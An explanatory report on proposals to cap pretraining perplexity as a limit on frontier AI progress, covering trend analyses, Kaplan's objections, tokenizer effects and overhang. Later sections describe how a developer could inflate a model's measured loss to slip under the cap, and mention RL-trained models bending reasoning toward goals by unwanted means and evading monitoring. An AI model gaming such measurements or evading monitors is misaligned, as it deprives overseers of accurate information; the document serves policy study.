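METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures two days after OpenAI published them. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models, excluding an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. These rates correspond to reductions in perplexity of about 2 percent and 14 percent a year.

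The factor of seven depends a lot on where the first line begins. The loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, roughly as much as it falls over the whole first line. It hardly moved after that, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. If the line began with GPT-4, it would be nearly flat, and the later fall would look far more than seven times as fast.

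How soon models reach Pachocki's window depends on which rate continues. The middle row here is the average over the almost four years between GPT-3.5 and the model at 0.76:

| Fall per year | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 | Time from 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 (2022 to early 2026) | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.06 (average since GPT-3.5) | 1 year | 1.3 years |
| 0.156 (since February 2026) | 5 months | 6 months |

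gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation under which the fastest rate would not last. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, gw writes, and then solved the problem with a model code-named Spud in about March 2026, close to METR's turning point. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account the steep fall is a backlog of ordinary human research reaching the models all at once, together with computing power that OpenAI had not yet been able to use. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, enough for another very large training run, which outsiders estimate takes three or four months. gw does not claim that this is certainly true, but thinks METR should have treated it as the explanation to beat.

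A second puzzle is that broad measures of capability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index that Ivanov used for open models, show no such break. METR researchers suggested in a note of 5 December that this could be because models differ in how much they gain from writing more output. They presented this as a hypothesis, in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article.

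Mowshowitz's reading of the curve suggests a related explanation, that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. Capability could therefore rise steadily while the loss stayed flat, and keep rising at a similar pace once pretraining began to contribute again. If so, the break in the loss curve reflects a change in the source of OpenAI's progress more than a change in its overall speed.

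### Anthropic's curve and Kaplan's three objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called the published data a valuable contribution and released Anthropic's own curve, which runs from the first Claude in 2023 to three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on the company's internal capability index.

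Anthropic scores its models on its own codebase, so a loss of 0.8 at one company does not correspond to 0.8 at the other. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news article, Kaplan considers only the slopes comparable. But the slopes also depend on the tokenizer. If one tokenizer produces 30 percent more tokens from the same code, the loss per token and its yearly fall are both smaller by a factor of 1.3. The percentage fall in loss avoids this problem but still depends on the code in the test.

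Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, for example to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss does not reflect progress from reinforcement learning. Companies can change the number by changing how they train a model or the format of the test. A cap would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to make progress.

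His figures for the first drawback include several models with nearly the same loss and very different scores on Anthropic's index:

| Model | Log-perplexity of the base model | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost equal among the three Claude models | 130 |
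| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | " | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | " | 140 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Ranking these four OpenAI models by loss alone would put the third-best model first and would not separate the best from the worst.

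The same table also contains evidence in favour of perplexity. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both chat models that answer without a long chain of reasoning, and their post-training is of a similar kind. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 nats lower and its index score is 10 points higher, so the model that predicts better is also more capable. Two models are too few to estimate a rate, but the pattern fits Pachocki's claim that pretraining supplies the intelligence and Kaplan's claim that the loss misses what happens after pretraining.

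### A small test made of one company's code

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI, suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve was an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out text is small. Mowshowitz thought an artefact was possible but unlikely.

Chance alone is a poor explanation for the steep part of the curve. If the losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of 2 nats and the test has only 10,000 tokens, the average loss has a standard error of 0.02 nats. That is about one year of progress at the early rate, but small next to the fall from about 0.9 to 0.76. The true error is larger because tokens in the same file are not independent, but much of it cancels when one compares the models because all the models are tested on the same tokens. The small differences in the flat part of the curve, including the 0.002 between o1 and o3, are much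 less certain.

A systematic error is harder to rule out. Raschka expects some pretraining gains to come from unexciting work such as deciding how much code to include in the training text. A company that raised the proportion of code would do better on a code test, even if its model became no better at predicting other text. Ivanov's study of open models is some evidence against this problem, since the models' perplexities on code, web pages and other text rose and fell together. The sharp drop in Anthropic's loss in November is also some evidence that OpenAI's result isn't peculiar to its own test, although the drop comes from a single model and Anthropic's test is also code.

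Outsiders could settle much of this with a larger and more varied test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could quite easily assemble a shared dataset for all the leading companies (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, a 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development). The dataset would have to stay private so that companies couldn't train on it.

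### Two laboratories with different tokenizers

OpenAI changed its tokenizer from cl100k to o200k between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the test code into 3 percent fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.94 per token instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be an improvement of more than 0.03, which the graph shows as less than 0.01. An uncorrected change could therefore have made the flat part of the curve look flatter than it was, but it could not have caused the acceleration two years later unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

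Manheim raised the same problem for comparisons between companies. Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose a model has a total loss of 900 nats on a piece of code. Over 1,000 tokens, that is 0.90 per token, about GPT-4's level. Over 1,300 tokens, it is 0.69, in the middle of the window where Pachocki expects new abilities. A common limit on loss per token would therefore stop one company years before the other for reasons unrelated to what their models can do. Anthropic also changed its tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7, which would cause a break in its own curve if the losses were per token and uncorrected.

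This objection is easy to answer because scoring in bits per byte on a shared text removes the difference in token counts. Mowshowitz adds that comparability between companies does not matter much at first. He most wants to see how perplexity changes from one model to the next within the same family.

### Progress after pretraining

Pachocki had already conceded that written reasoning improves models without lowering their perplexity, and Kaplan's pairs show how large the improvement can be. Ivanov estimated from open models that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

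Larsen and colleagues are less optimistic about what a cap would prevent. They find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then most likely build still more capable systems despite the cap. They conclude that a lasting slowdown will need other limits too, but they don't see this as a reason against adopting a perplexity limit first. An incomplete rule would do harm only if it crowded out better ones, and they think a first standard would more likely make it easier to add others.

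Kaplan worries that a cap would change the kind of progress as well as its speed. Companies that could no longer improve the base model would scale up reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results that score well. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own. Pachocki described one in September, when he said that a model that thinks in generally well-meaning terms can, after enough training on very hard objectives, learn to bend its reasoning to reach the goal.

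Pachocki and Kaplan therefore disagree mainly about which kind of progress is harder to control. Progress in pretraining makes models smarter in ways that leave no written trace. Progress in reinforcement learning usually shows up in a chain of thought that a monitor can read, but it also gives the model an incentive to pursue its goal by unwanted means. Neither company has published a measurement that compares the two risks, and the case for a cap on perplexity depends a good deal on how they compare.

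Kaplan proposes using three measures together: a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He offered to share data with OpenAI and others. The first and third would reflect progress from reinforcement learning, and the second measures the danger itself. All three would be harder to define than a loss, and models outgrow general capability tests, which is the problem Pachocki started from.

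### Raising the score on purpose

Until now, a company has had every reason to make its perplexity as low as possible, but under a cap, a company with a strong model would want a high one. Like Ivanov, Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z and so has an infinite perplexity.

An infinite score would be easy to notice, so a company that wanted to cheat would choose something milder. Suppose a model with a true loss of 0.70 assigns a probability of one in a billion to a kind of token that makes up one in 200 of the test's tokens. Each occurrence adds 20.7 nats to the total loss, which raises the average by 0.10, so the model scores 0.80. The company could also flatten all the probabilities. When Zeineldeen and colleagues tried this in a speech recogniser, the transcripts barely changed.

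An auditor could undo simple flattening of this kind by rescaling the model's raw scores by several constants and keeping the lowest loss. Larsen and colleagues suggest having technically competent auditors read the training code and datasets. Auditors could also briefly train the model further to bring out any ability the company had hidden.

Other cases would be hard to judge even with full access. A company might train its models to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in hidden words, and its score for predicting the next token would get worse for reasons unrelated to the cap. It might change its tokenizer, or add training data that happens to raise the loss in a way a short round of training cannot undo. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unclear what counts as cheating. They expect auditors to catch the worst attempts and hope developers will amend the standard as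 new attempts appear.

It is still undecided who would do the checking. Pachocki's essay does not name a judge, and neither does the 30 November essay by Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which says the company paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September. Kaplan's reply discusses outside checks, including evaluators who work inside the companies.

### The case for an incomplete limit

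A cap on perplexity stops companies from training better base models, but not from discovering how to train them. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stock of better, unused training methods an overhang. If someone leaked or stole these methods, another developer could move ahead quickly. If a company broke the agreement, or the industry relaxed it, models might soon be nearly as good as they would have been without it. Kaplan raises the same possibility, according to Lorica.

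Almost any way of slowing AI development creates an overhang. If companies moved computing power from capabilities research to safety, they could move it back. If they delayed releases, they would have stronger models ready to release. Larsen and colleagues argue that a temporary delay is still worthwhile unless the harm from the later burst of progress outweighs the benefit of the extra time. A perplexity cap would leave a slightly smaller overhang than a cap on all capabilities, because post-training could continue to improve.

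They considered a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no models with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think this would help if a reasonable third party adjudicated it, though less than other ways of slowing development. They would support it more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods. They are not very worried by the uncertainty about the floor and about which abilities a given score brings, because it affects only when to impose a limit, and they think it is already time to slow down.
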